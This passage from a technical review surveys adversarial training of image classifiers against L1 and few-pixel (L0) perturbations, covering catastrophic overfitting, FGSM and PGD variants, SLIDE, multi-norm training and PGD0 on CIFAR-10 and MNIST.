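# Adversarial training of image classifiers against L1 and few-pixel (L0) perturbations

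## The threat models, adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting

An image classifier, now nearly always a neural network, takes an image and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny, chosen changes to an image can make such a network pick the wrong class, even though the image looks the same to a person. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change, written δ, the perturbation. In adversarial training, the most dependable practical defence so far, the developer attacks the network throughout training and has it learn from the altered images. Most work on adversarial training concerns perturbations that change every pixel a little. L1 and L0 perturbations have been harder to train against. An L1 perturbation has a limit on its total size, so an attacker can concentrate it in a few places, while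 an L0 perturbation alters only a few pixels but may change them completely.

### What the attacker may change

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values (red, green and blue), so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers scale these to between 0 and 1. A perturbation is another list of 3,072 numbers, which the attacker adds to the image.

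A threat model is the set of perturbations an attacker may use, and its budget, ε, bounds their size. Common threat models measure size differently. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives 8/255 and 0.5 as the standard budgets for L∞ and L2 and uses 12 for L1. Work on few-pixel (L0) attacks usually lets the attacker change up to 20 pixels.

| Threat model | Size of δ | Usual CIFAR-10 budget | Spread as widely as possible | Largest change to one colour value |
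|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest single change | 8/255 (about 0.031) | all 3,072 values by 8/255 | 0.031 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 | 0.5 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 12 | all 3,072 values by about 1/255 | 1 |
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 20 pixels | 60 values by any amount | 1 |

An L∞ attacker can change every pixel slightly but cannot change any pixel by much. An L0 attacker can change 20 pixels of a 32×32 image to any colour but must leave the other 1,004 alone. An L1 attacker with a budget of 12 can shift every value by a barely measurable amount, turn four black pixels white (changing twelve values by 1 each), or do anything in between. L2 is closer to L∞, because squaring makes large individual changes use up more of the budget.

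These sets only partly overlap. A full-strength L∞ perturbation has an L1 size of about 96, eight times the L1 budget, while the four white pixels exceed the L∞ limit by a factor of thirty. Robustness in one threat model therefore does not guarantee robustness in another. Croce and Hein tested a network that Engstrom and colleagues had trained against L∞ attacks. It classified 88.7% of unaltered images correctly, but only 4.9% under strong L1 attacks.

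All four threat models also require every value in the altered image to stay between 0 and 1. This box constraint hardly matters when each value moves by 0.031, but it matters a good deal when an attacker wants to change one value as much as possible.

### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the loss small, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct class. Adversarial training asks for a small loss on the worst image the attacker could produce:

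$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\theta), \qquad L_i(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \ell\big(y_i,\ f_\theta(x_i + \delta)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $x_i$ the $i$-th image, $y_i$ its correct class, $f_\theta$ the network and Δ the threat model, so $L_i$ is the highest loss an attacker can cause on image $i$. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Solving the inner problem exactly is NP-hard, so practical methods approximate it, and most of the difficulties arise from poor approximations.

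The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Madry and colleagues made the basis of adversarial training in 2017. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) For each image it runs as follows:

1. Start from δ = 0, or from a random point inside the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
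3. Take a step that raises the loss.
4. If the result lies outside the allowed set, replace it by the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
5. Go back to the second step, usually 10 or 20 times in all, and then update the weights on the final altered image.

The third instruction needs a direction, and the best one depends on the threat model. Over a short distance the loss is roughly linear, so a perturbation δ raises it by about the sum of each change times the matching entry of the gradient $w$. Under L∞ each value can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the steepest step is $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, however small that gradient is. Under L2 the limit ε applies to the length of the whole perturbation, and the steepest step changes each value in proportion to its gradient,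 giving $\delta = \varepsilon \, w / \lVert w \rVert_2$. Projection for L∞ clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε, and projection for L2 scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a trained model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker works within the budget. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed, and many defences that looked strong have later failed against better attacks. Current papers therefore test with PGD of 50 steps and ten random restarts, or with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

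### One step instead of ten

PGD training takes more compute as the number of attack steps grows, because each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, takes a single full-length step in the steepest direction under the L∞ norm. Training on FGSM examples takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training, compared with roughly eleven times as much for a 10-step attack.

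For years most researchers dismissed single-step FGSM training because PGD attacks could still fool the resulting models. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revisited the method, starting each attack at a random point inside the allowed set instead of at the clean image. The paper's experiments trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. With attacks started at the clean image, the model reached 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Random starts raised robust accuracy to 44.01%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 returned it to 0.00%. Seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% robust accuracy but took 68.8 minutes, compared with about 12 for the single-step run.

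In the early epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the failed runs gained real robustness, then lost all of it within an epoch or two. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The model still resists the attack it trains on but has almost no defence against a stronger one. The failure doesn't show in the training loss, which only measures the single-step attack. To detect it with little extra computation, Wong and colleagues ran a 5-step PGD attack on one small batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy plunged. This preserved 38.86% robust accuracy in the run that would have ended at zero, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% at that early point.

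### Why the collapse happens under L∞

Wong and colleagues suspected that catastrophic overfitting came from a lack of variety in the training perturbations. FGSM from a clean start moves each value by exactly plus or minus ε, so it only produces perturbations at the corners of the allowed set, and a network might become robust only there. A random start also produces perturbations in the interior.

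Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), tested and rejected the idea that training only on corners of the L∞ ball causes catastrophic overfitting. They ran ordinary 10-step PGD training but moved every final perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% without this change, so training on corners alone does no harm if the corner is chosen over several steps. They also found that a random start only delays the collapse to larger perturbations. FGSM training worked up to 9/255 with a random start and 6/255 without one, but even with the random start, robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

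Their explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation. The noise and the gradient step partly cancel, and clipping shortens the result further, so at the recommended settings the average perturbation is as long as one that moves every value by about 7/255. If so, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start should do about as well. It reached 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start, both with early stopping.

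Length matters because FGSM relies on a linear approximation. If the gradient were the same everywhere in the allowed set, one sign step would be the exact worst case. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x \ell(x),\ \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\right)\right], \quad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^d$$

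where $d$ is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A value of 1 means a locally linear loss; a value near 0 means that the gradient at the image is no guide to the gradient a short distance away. In their FGSM run the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, all within about an epoch.

Those three events coincide, which does not show what causes what, but two experiments provide stronger evidence. In a network with a single layer of four filters, which also collapsed, one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. More directly, adding a penalty on misaligned gradients to the training loss prevented the collapse in full-size networks, even at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255. This penalty, called GradAlign, requires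 differentiating through a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM and removes much of FGSM's speed advantage.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute catastrophic overfitting to the size of the perturbations. FGSM training uses only the end point of the attack path, so a network can learn to classify that point correctly while misclassifying a stretch of the path leading to it. Consistent with this explanation, *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that small FGSM perturbations fooled the model more than large ones after catastrophic overfitting, the opposite of what happens in a robust model. Its experiments compared perturbations at 20%, 60% and 100% of full length. Kim and colleagues' remedy is to check points along the path and train on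 the shortest perturbation that fools the model.

The remedy that caught on was more noise. In *Make Some Noise*, De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) noticed that the larger the random start, the more of the gradient step clipping removes. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as ordinary data augmentation. It adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to the image, takes a full FGSM step from there, and does not clip the result. It matched or beat GradAlign across a wide range of perturbation budgets with a third of the compute. It is also evidence against the short-perturbation explanation, at least as a complete one, because N-FGSM perturbations are on average longer than those of Wong and colleagues and the collapse still does not occur. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface stays smooth under their method, much as it does with GradAlign, so local linearity remains the common factor.

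### L∞ single-step training in 2025 and 2026

Comparisons between these methods used to be unreliable because papers used different networks, training schedules and extra data. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty of the methods under one protocol, training a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with no outside data and three random seeds. They also used weight averaging for every method, which means they evaluated a running mean of the network's weights. Selected CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 follow.

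| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 s |
| NuAT (single-step, penalty on output changes) | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 s |
| LIET (single-step, removes label information from the attack) | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 s |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 s |
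| Method of Kim and colleagues | 38.33% ± 1.55 | 2,121 s |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 s |

The best single-step methods are thus within half a point of multi-step training at around 40% of its running time. Plain FGSM scores above 0% because the protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best validation robustness, which usually predates the collapse. The method of Kim and colleagues keeps a high clean accuracy (84.80%) and scores 51.46% against 50-step PGD, thirteen points more than against AutoAttack, which shows why the choice of test attack matters. Stability remains a problem. NuAT, nearly the best method on CIFAR-10, reached 14.41% on the harder CIFAR-100, compared with 26.90% for multi-step training.

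Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, asked what happens when the norm of the attack step itself varies. Their starting observation was that L∞ training at 8/255 collapses while L2 training does not, although the L2 budget in that comparison was 32/255, a quarter of the usual 0.5. Between the two lies a whole family of norms, indexed by a number p that runs from 2 to infinity, and for each p the steepest single step is

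$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w) \cdot \left| \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert_q} \right|^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

With p = 2 this step is the scaled gradient, and as p grows it approaches the sign step. On CIFAR-10, training with p of 32 or more gave better robustness at first, but the robustness then collapsed. Training with low values of p was stable but gave weak robustness. On CIFAR-100, the collapse occurred from p = 16 upward.

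Mehouachi and Jabari trace this to concentrated gradients. When a few hundred of the 3,072 entries hold most of the gradient's size, the L2 step changes mostly those entries. The sign step moves every entry equally far, including the small ones, whose signs can flip with small fluctuations. They measure concentration by $(\lVert w \rVert_1 / \lVert w \rVert_2)^2$, which runs from 1, when a single entry holds everything, to 3,072, when all are equal. This value drops sharply as the collapse sets in. Their method computes it for each image and lowers p when the gradient is concentrated. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, the method kept 19.79% robust accuracy at 6/255, against 17.12% for N-FGSM and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Under the protocol of Pan and Yao it reached 49.62% on CIFAR-10, but only with a noisy start and a consistency penalty added, so adapting the norm alone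 does not close the gap.

Later papers have proposed other explanations for catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a model loses almost all the features it had been using for several classes at once when catastrophic overfitting occurs. The paper also distinguishes this collapse from robust overfitting, the slow decline in test robustness when adversarial training of any kind runs too long. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the single-step perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that a network learns to respond to instead of the image.

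*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed look at catastrophic overfitting as it happens. Pan saved the weights of a plain FGSM run every 100 batches and found that between two neighbouring checkpoints robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The running average of the weights kept a robust accuracy of 44–46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed about 70% of the robustness. Because the loss is almost flat along that line, gradient descent does not undo the drift.

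Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever validation robustness falls more than 8 points below its best. A strong single-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset. With it, the method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and did not collapse in any of four runs. This evidence is limited, because the reset was triggered in only one of those runs, and Pan calculates that four runs without collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails with plain FGSM, whose averaged weights eventually drift as well.

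### The puzzle under L1 and L0

The literature has a workable explanation of catastrophic overfitting in the L∞ case. A single gradient step becomes a bad attack once the loss stops being locally linear, and taking several steps or doing anything else that keeps the loss smooth fixes the problem. Two steps are not always enough, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw 2-step PGD training collapse at large perturbation budgets, but 10 steps prevent collapse at all the usual budgets.

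Croce and Hein found that L1 training is prone to catastrophic overfitting even with multi-step PGD at the usual budget of 12. Training against few-pixel attacks can also collapse with many steps, and the L∞ remedies do not carry over to its single-step version. Training has been found to grow more stable as p falls from infinity to 2, but the L1 results suggest that this trend does not continue to p = 1. Mehouachi and Jabari leave the range from 1 to 2 to future work. One difference under L1 is that the steepest step, ignoring the box constraint, puts the entire budget on the one colour value with the largest gradient, so ten such steps from a clean image can change at most ten of its 3,072 values.

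## 2019–2020: the first attempts against L1 and few-pixel attacks

The steepest PGD step under L1 changes a single colour value, so the first groups to train against L1 attacks had to find a substitute for that step.

### The steepest L1 step changes one value

With $w$ again the gradient, a small perturbation δ raises the loss by about $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. An L1 attacker can choose any δ whose absolute changes add up to at most ε, so this rise has a ceiling:

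$$\sum_i w_i \delta_i \ \le\ \max_i |w_i| \cdot \sum_i |\delta_i| \ \le\ \varepsilon \max_i |w_i|$$

Only one kind of perturbation is sure to reach the ceiling, the one that spends everything on the value $j$ with the largest gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w_j)\, e_j, \qquad j = \arg\max_i |w_i|$$

Here $e_j$ is the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. A unit of change counts equally toward the L1 norm in any input value, so the whole budget goes to the value where a unit of change raises the loss most, even if another value is almost as good.

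This step is nearly useless on a real image because a colour value can move by at most 1, while the usual budget is 12. A full-length step on one value overshoots the pixel range and leaves at least eleven twelfths of the budget unused. An attacker who takes shorter steps needs at least twelve of them to use the whole budget, and about 24 if the chosen values start at mid-grey, where each can move by only 0.5. The 10-step attack usual in L∞ training is therefore too short, and an attack with dozens of steps makes training take several times more computation.

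### SLIDE: thirty values instead of one

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed a denser step. They called the attack Sparse L1 Descent, or SLIDE, and it repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient, and ignore entries that would push a colour value past 0 or 1 when it is already there. Without this rule the attack can pick the same stuck value again and again.
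2. Find the entries with the largest absolute gradient. With the cut-off at the 99th percentile these are the top 1%, about 31 of 3,072.
3. Move those 31 values equally far, each in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the changes add up to a chosen step size.
4. Project the perturbation back to an L1 size of at most ε.

The projection subtracts one common amount η from the size of every change and sets to zero any change smaller than η:

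$$\delta'_i = \mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\cdot\max(|\delta_i| - \eta,\ 0), \qquad \eta \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i |\delta'_i| = \varepsilon$$

If three values have changed by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 and the budget is 1.2, subtracting 0.1 from each change gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1.2. Every step that exceeds the budget reduces all the changes by the same amount, so a change that the attack makes only once soon shrinks to zero. The final perturbation can therefore be sparse even though each step is fairly dense. A last operation clips the image to the range 0 to 1. Projecting and then clipping only approximates the nearest point that satisfies both limits, and Croce and Hein worked out the exact projection in 2021.

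On an undefended network, SLIDE reached a much higher loss than steps that change one value at a time in the same number of iterations, and it did about as well as EAD, a slower attack that solves an optimisation problem for each image.

In a footnote to an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh report that when they trained with SLIDE at a constant percentile, the model overfitted and failed to become robust in general. They instead drew the percentile at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack, so that a step could change anywhere from 15 to 614 values. They also found 10 steps too weak and used 20. They gave no figures for the failed runs, but the description matches what Wong and colleagues would soon call catastrophic overfitting. However, the attack had at least 10 steps, which is normally enough to prevent this collapse under L∞.

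With the remedy, Tramèr and Boneh successfully trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 205 epochs with early stopping, at an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. It classified 90.8% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 66.6% against SLIDE with 100 steps and 20 restarts, 66.6% against EAD, and 66.2% against all the tested L1 attacks combined. The small gap between SLIDE, the attack used in training, and the full set is a good sign, since a model that had merely adapted to SLIDE should have done worse against the others.

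### Models that resisted only their own attack

At the larger budget of 12, two other groups got a very different result.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, used a similar step. At each iteration, their attack picked a random number between 5 and 20, changed that many input values, and split a total step of 1.0 equally among them. They ran 50 iterations per training batch and trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 for 50 epochs. Against a 100-step version of the same attack, the L1-trained model kept 69.1% accuracy on the first 1,000 test images. The pointwise attack, which uses only the network's predicted class and no gradients, cut that to 8.4%. All the L1 attacks together left 7.9%, so the model had almost no L1 robustness, and its clean accuracy of 73.3% was the lowest in the comparison.

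The pointwise attack and the other gradient-free attack in that test, which turns random pixels black or white and left 35.5% accuracy, are L0 attacks whose perturbations happen to fall within the L1 budget. Adding an attack designed for L1 could only have lowered the score further.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, saw the same pattern with a different attack. They trained on half unaltered images and half images perturbed by 50-step L1 PGD at ε = 12, then tested with PGD and with the Brendel–Bethge attack, run for 1,000 optimisation steps. Accuracy fell from 70.3% against PGD to 22.4% against Brendel–Bethge for a ResNet-20, from 72.2% to 24.8% for a VGG-16, and from 71.4% to 23.1% for a WideResNet-28-10, so the size and design of the network made little difference.

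A weak test attack could explain part of this gap. An undefended ResNet-20 kept 31.7% accuracy under PGD but 0% under Brendel–Bethge, so this version of PGD missed many adversarial examples. But for models that Liu and colleagues had trained against L2 attacks, L∞ attacks or several norms at once, accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most about six points. Only the L1-trained model had a gap of 48 points, because it had learned to resist the particular perturbations that PGD produced.

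These failed runs differed from Tramèr and Boneh's successful one in three ways. Their budget was 1.5 times as large, neither stopped early, and the steps of Maini and colleagues were much sparser, changing 5 to 20 values rather than 15 to 614. Maini and colleagues and Tramèr and Boneh all used random sparsity, so randomness alone is not enough, but nobody in 2019 or 2020 varied the three factors one at a time to see which mattered.

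Results on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale handwritten digits, did not reveal the problem. At a budget of 10, Maini and colleagues' L1-trained model kept 70.0% accuracy under all L1 attacks together, and Tramèr and Boneh's kept 78.5%.

### Training on several norms at once

Both groups whose L1 models failed were mainly interested in training a single network to resist L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together. Tramèr and Boneh had introduced two ways to do this. Both schemes run a separate attack for each norm on every image. The "max" scheme trains on whichever result has the highest loss, while the "average" scheme trains on all the results. The computation needed for the attacks grows in proportion to the number of norms.

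Maini and colleagues objected that each attack in these schemes works alone, although the attacker can use any of the three sets. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, merges the attacks. At every iteration it computes three candidate steps from the same current perturbation, one per norm, and projects each into its own set:

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = P_p\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big), \qquad p \in \{1, 2, \infty\}$$

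Here $v_p$ is the step for norm $p$ and $P_p$ is the projection for that norm. The attack keeps the candidate with the highest loss and starts the next iteration from it. It can begin with L∞ steps that change the whole image and finish with L1 steps that change only a few values. The result always lies inside at least one of the three sets.

The accuracies below are on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 0.03 for L∞. Maini and colleagues trained the ResNet-18, and Liu and colleagues trained the ResNet-20.

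| Training attacks | ResNet-18, unaltered images | ResNet-18, L1 attacks | ResNet-20, L1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 73.3% | 7.9% | 22.3% |
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 46.6% | 34.2% |
| All three, max | 81.0% | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| All three, average | 84.6% | 54.0% | 44.9% |
| All three, multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 53.0% | 43.7% |

Training on L1 attacks alone gave much less L1 robustness than training on L2 attacks alone, and training on mixtures of attacks gave the most. With one L1 attack alone, training produced a model with 7.9% robust accuracy against L1 attacks. When Maini and colleagues trained on the same attack together with L2 and L∞ examples, the figure was 54.0%.

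Geometry explains part of this. An L1 perturbation of size 12 spread evenly over $n$ values has an L2 length of $12/\sqrt{n}$, which is within the L2 budget of 0.5 once $n$ reaches 576. L2 training therefore already covers L1 perturbations spread over a fifth of the image or more, leaving only the concentrated ones. The extra examples probably explain the rest, because they kept the network from using the shortcut. A network can lower its loss on sparse L1 examples by adapting to the patterns of one attack, but this doesn't lower its loss on L2 and L∞ examples, whose attacks are much harder to exploit. Neither group tested this directly.

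Tramèr and Boneh's results at the smaller budget, ε = 7.8, support the idea that mixed training outperformed pure L1 training at ε = 12 only because pure L1 training had broken down. At 7.8, pure L1 training did not break down and reached 66.2% L1 accuracy. Adding L∞ attacks lowered this to 62.5% with the max scheme and 60.8% with the average scheme.

Their theory predicts such a loss. They analysed a toy problem with two classes, in which one strong feature usually equals the label (+1 or −1) and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. An L∞ attacker can shift all the weak features enough to make them look like the other class, but cannot flip the strong one. An L1 attacker can flip the strong feature, but cannot shift all the weak ones enough. An input with a positive strong feature and negative weak features could thus be a positive example after an L∞ attack or a negative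 example after an L1 attack, and no classifier can distinguish the two cases. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, so on average it cannot beat guessing. Natural images are less extreme, but the example explains why a defence against both norms might have to give up some robustness.

The mixed schemes also took a good deal of tuning. To get their best max and average models on CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues had to reduce the L2 training budget to 0.3, because the norms were out of balance at 0.5, and they stopped the max run early. In their MNIST hyperparameter search, only 10% of the max runs passed 40% accuracy against the three norms combined, while about 40% of the multi-steepest-descent runs passed 50%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against the three norms combined was 47.0% for multi steepest descent, 40.6% for average and 34.9% for max. Multi steepest descent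 also trained fastest. Liu and colleagues measured 7.7 hours for 40 epochs on a ResNet-20, against 12.4 for max and 20.4 for average.

Mixed training did not always prevent gradient masking, in which a network resists gradient attacks but remains vulnerable to others. Tramèr and Boneh found one cause on MNIST, where most pixels are exactly 0. A network trained against L∞ attacks of size 0.3 learns first-layer filters that output nothing until a pixel rises above 0.3. An L1 attacker can raise a background pixel past that threshold and change the prediction, but the filter's gradient is 0 when the pixel is 0, so it doesn't show which pixel to raise. The L∞-trained network kept 66.9% accuracy against SLIDE but only 12.1% once they added attacks that do not depend on these gradients. Their max and average models on MNIST learned the same kind of filter. Because of gradient masking, careful papers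 from then on included at least one gradient-free attack in an L1 evaluation.

Liu and colleagues proposed changing the network itself, using gated batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal signals using running averages. In the gated version, each layer keeps four sets of averages, for unaltered, L1, L2 and L∞ inputs, and a small subnetwork predicts which kind of input it has received. They reported 57.7% accuracy under L1 attacks, well above every entry in the table. However, that figure may overstate the network's robustness. The L1 Brendel–Bethge attack was stronger than L1 PGD on every other ResNet-20 in their CIFAR-10 comparison, but on the gated one it left 69.1% accuracy while PGD left 58.5%. The gated VGG-16 and WideResNet-28-10 showed the same reversal. When a normally stronger attack does worse, the network may be obstructing the attack rather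 than resisting the perturbation. Stronger L1 attacks from 2021 onward lowered many of the L1 scores from these years.

### Few-pixel attacks and PGD0

For L0, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, adapted PGD to a limit on the number of changed pixels. Their attack, PGD0, first takes an ordinary gradient step that moves every pixel:

$$y = x^{(t)} + \eta\, \frac{\nabla \ell(x^{(t)})}{\lVert \nabla \ell(x^{(t)}) \rVert_1}$$

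It then has to return to the nearest image that differs from the original $x$ in at most $k$ pixels. It clips each colour value of $y$ to the range 0 to 1, giving $z$, and calculates for each pixel $i$ how much the distance to $y$ would grow if that pixel went back to its original colour:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{c=1}^{3} (y_{ic} - x_{ic})^2 - \sum_{c=1}^{3} (y_{ic} - z_{ic})^2$$

The sum runs over the three colours. PGD0 keeps the clipped colours for the $k$ pixels with the largest $\phi_i$ and resets all the others. If a colour value can move a distance $a$ before it hits 0 or 1, and the step moves it by $m \ge a$, it contributes $a(2m - a)$ to $\phi_i$. The selection favours pixels with both a strong gradient and plenty of room to change.

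This projection gives the exact nearest point and takes little more than a sort. But the L0 set, unlike the L1, L2 and L∞ sets, is not convex, meaning that the straight line between two of its members can leave the set. For example, if two perturbations each change 20 pixels and have none in common, their average changes 40 pixels and breaks the limit. The L0 set is a union of separate boxes, one for each of the more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels from 1,024. Raising the loss inside one box is easy, but finding a good box is hard, and projection is bad at moving between them.

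Projection onto the L0 constraint can keep an attack stuck on one pixel even if changing another would fool the network. Suppose an image has two greyscale pixels, both originally black, and the attacker may change only one. The attack has already turned pixel A white, a change of 1. The gradient now favours pixel B, so the next step raises B by 0.3. The projection keeps A because its change is larger, and resets B to 0. This can repeat at every later step. Under an L1 budget of 1, the projection would instead subtract 0.15 from each change, leaving A at 0.85 and B at 0.15, so B could keep growing over later steps.

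The perturbation can also change abruptly. If the 20th and 21st pixels have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the gradient can swap their ranks, so that one replaces the other in the perturbation. Projection onto a convex set avoids such jumps because it never moves two points further apart.

Longer steps help a new pixel displace an old one in a single move, but they also send the chosen pixels straight to extreme colours. Croce and Hein trained with steps of total size 30000/255, or about 118, which is nearly ten times the standard L1 budget. Their training attack could change up to 20 pixels and took 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. They trained for 100 epochs, and their CIFAR-10 network had eight convolutional layers.

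They tested on 500 images and let the attacks change fewer pixels than in training, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for MNIST. Besides PGD0, they ran CornerSearch, their own gradient-free attack. CornerSearch sets each pixel to each of the eight extreme colours (every combination of red, green and blue at 0 or 1), ranks these single-pixel changes by their effect on the network's output, and then tries random combinations that favour the highest-ranked ones. It needed to change a median of two pixels to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network. It took 3.6 seconds per image, compared with 0.19 for PGD0, which made it too slow to use in training.

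| Training attack | CIFAR-10, PGD0 | CIFAR-10, CornerSearch | MNIST, PGD0 | MNIST, CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| L∞ | 22.6% | 10.8% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 25.4% | 13.8% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| L0 (PGD0) | 54.8% | 46.0% | 74.6% | 39.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the L0-trained model had more than three times the accuracy of any other model under CornerSearch. Its clean accuracy was 82.3%, six points below that of the undefended network and slightly above those of the L2- and L∞-trained models. Its advantage was smaller on MNIST, where the lower of the two scores in each row was 39.8% for L0 training and 34.0% for L2 training. L0 training also lowered clean accuracy on MNIST from 99.2% to 96.4%.

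Like the failed L1 models, though to a lesser degree, the MNIST model did worse against an attack it had not trained on, scoring 74.6% against its training attack and 35 points lower against a different one. On CIFAR-10 the gap was only nine points, so PGD0 training looked like a workable defence until researchers retested such models with stronger few-pixel attacks in 2024.

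## 2021: how the pixel range changes the L1 problem

The first L1 attacks dealt with the pixel range last. SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues both projected each perturbation onto the L1 ball, the set of perturbations whose absolute changes add up to at most ε, and then clipped the image to the range 0 to 1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein showed that this shortcut weakens the attack and that the pixel range also changes which step is steepest. An altered image $z$ has to satisfy both limits at once, so the attacker's real choice is the overlap of the ball and the box:

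$$S = \Big\{ z \ :\ \sum_i |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon,\quad 0 \le z_i \le 1 \text{ for every } i \Big\}$$

### How much of the ball lies outside the box

With only three colour values, the L1 ball is an octahedron, and at each of its six tips one value has changed by the full ε and the others stay the same. The steepest L1 step points toward one of these tips. For a full image at ε = 12, each tip lies 12 units from the image, but the box is only one unit wide, so every tip is at least 11 units outside it. Cutting off the tips leaves S, which has many more corners. At a typical corner of S, some values have moved to 0 or 1, at most one has moved part of the way, and the rest are unchanged.

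Cutting the ball down to the pixel range barely matters for L∞ and L2. The L∞ ball is a box, so its overlap with the pixel range is also a box, and clipping each value separately finds the nearest point in it exactly. At 8/255, only values within 8/255 of black or full brightness lose any of their range, about one in sixteen if the values are evenly spread. With an L2 budget of 0.5, no value can change by more than 0.5, and the pixel range barely affects a perturbation spread over the whole image. Of the three norms, only L1 has a usual budget much larger than the width of the pixel range.

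### Projecting onto the overlap

Suppose an attack step proposes to change value $i$ by an amount of size $m_i$. The room $\gamma_i$ is the largest change the box allows in that direction, which is $1 - x_i$ for a value that goes up and $x_i$ for one that goes down. The nearest image in S never moves a value against the proposed direction, so the projection only has to find the sizes $a_i$ of the changes:

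$$\min_{a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (m_i - a_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_i \le \varepsilon, \quad 0 \le a_i \le \gamma_i$$

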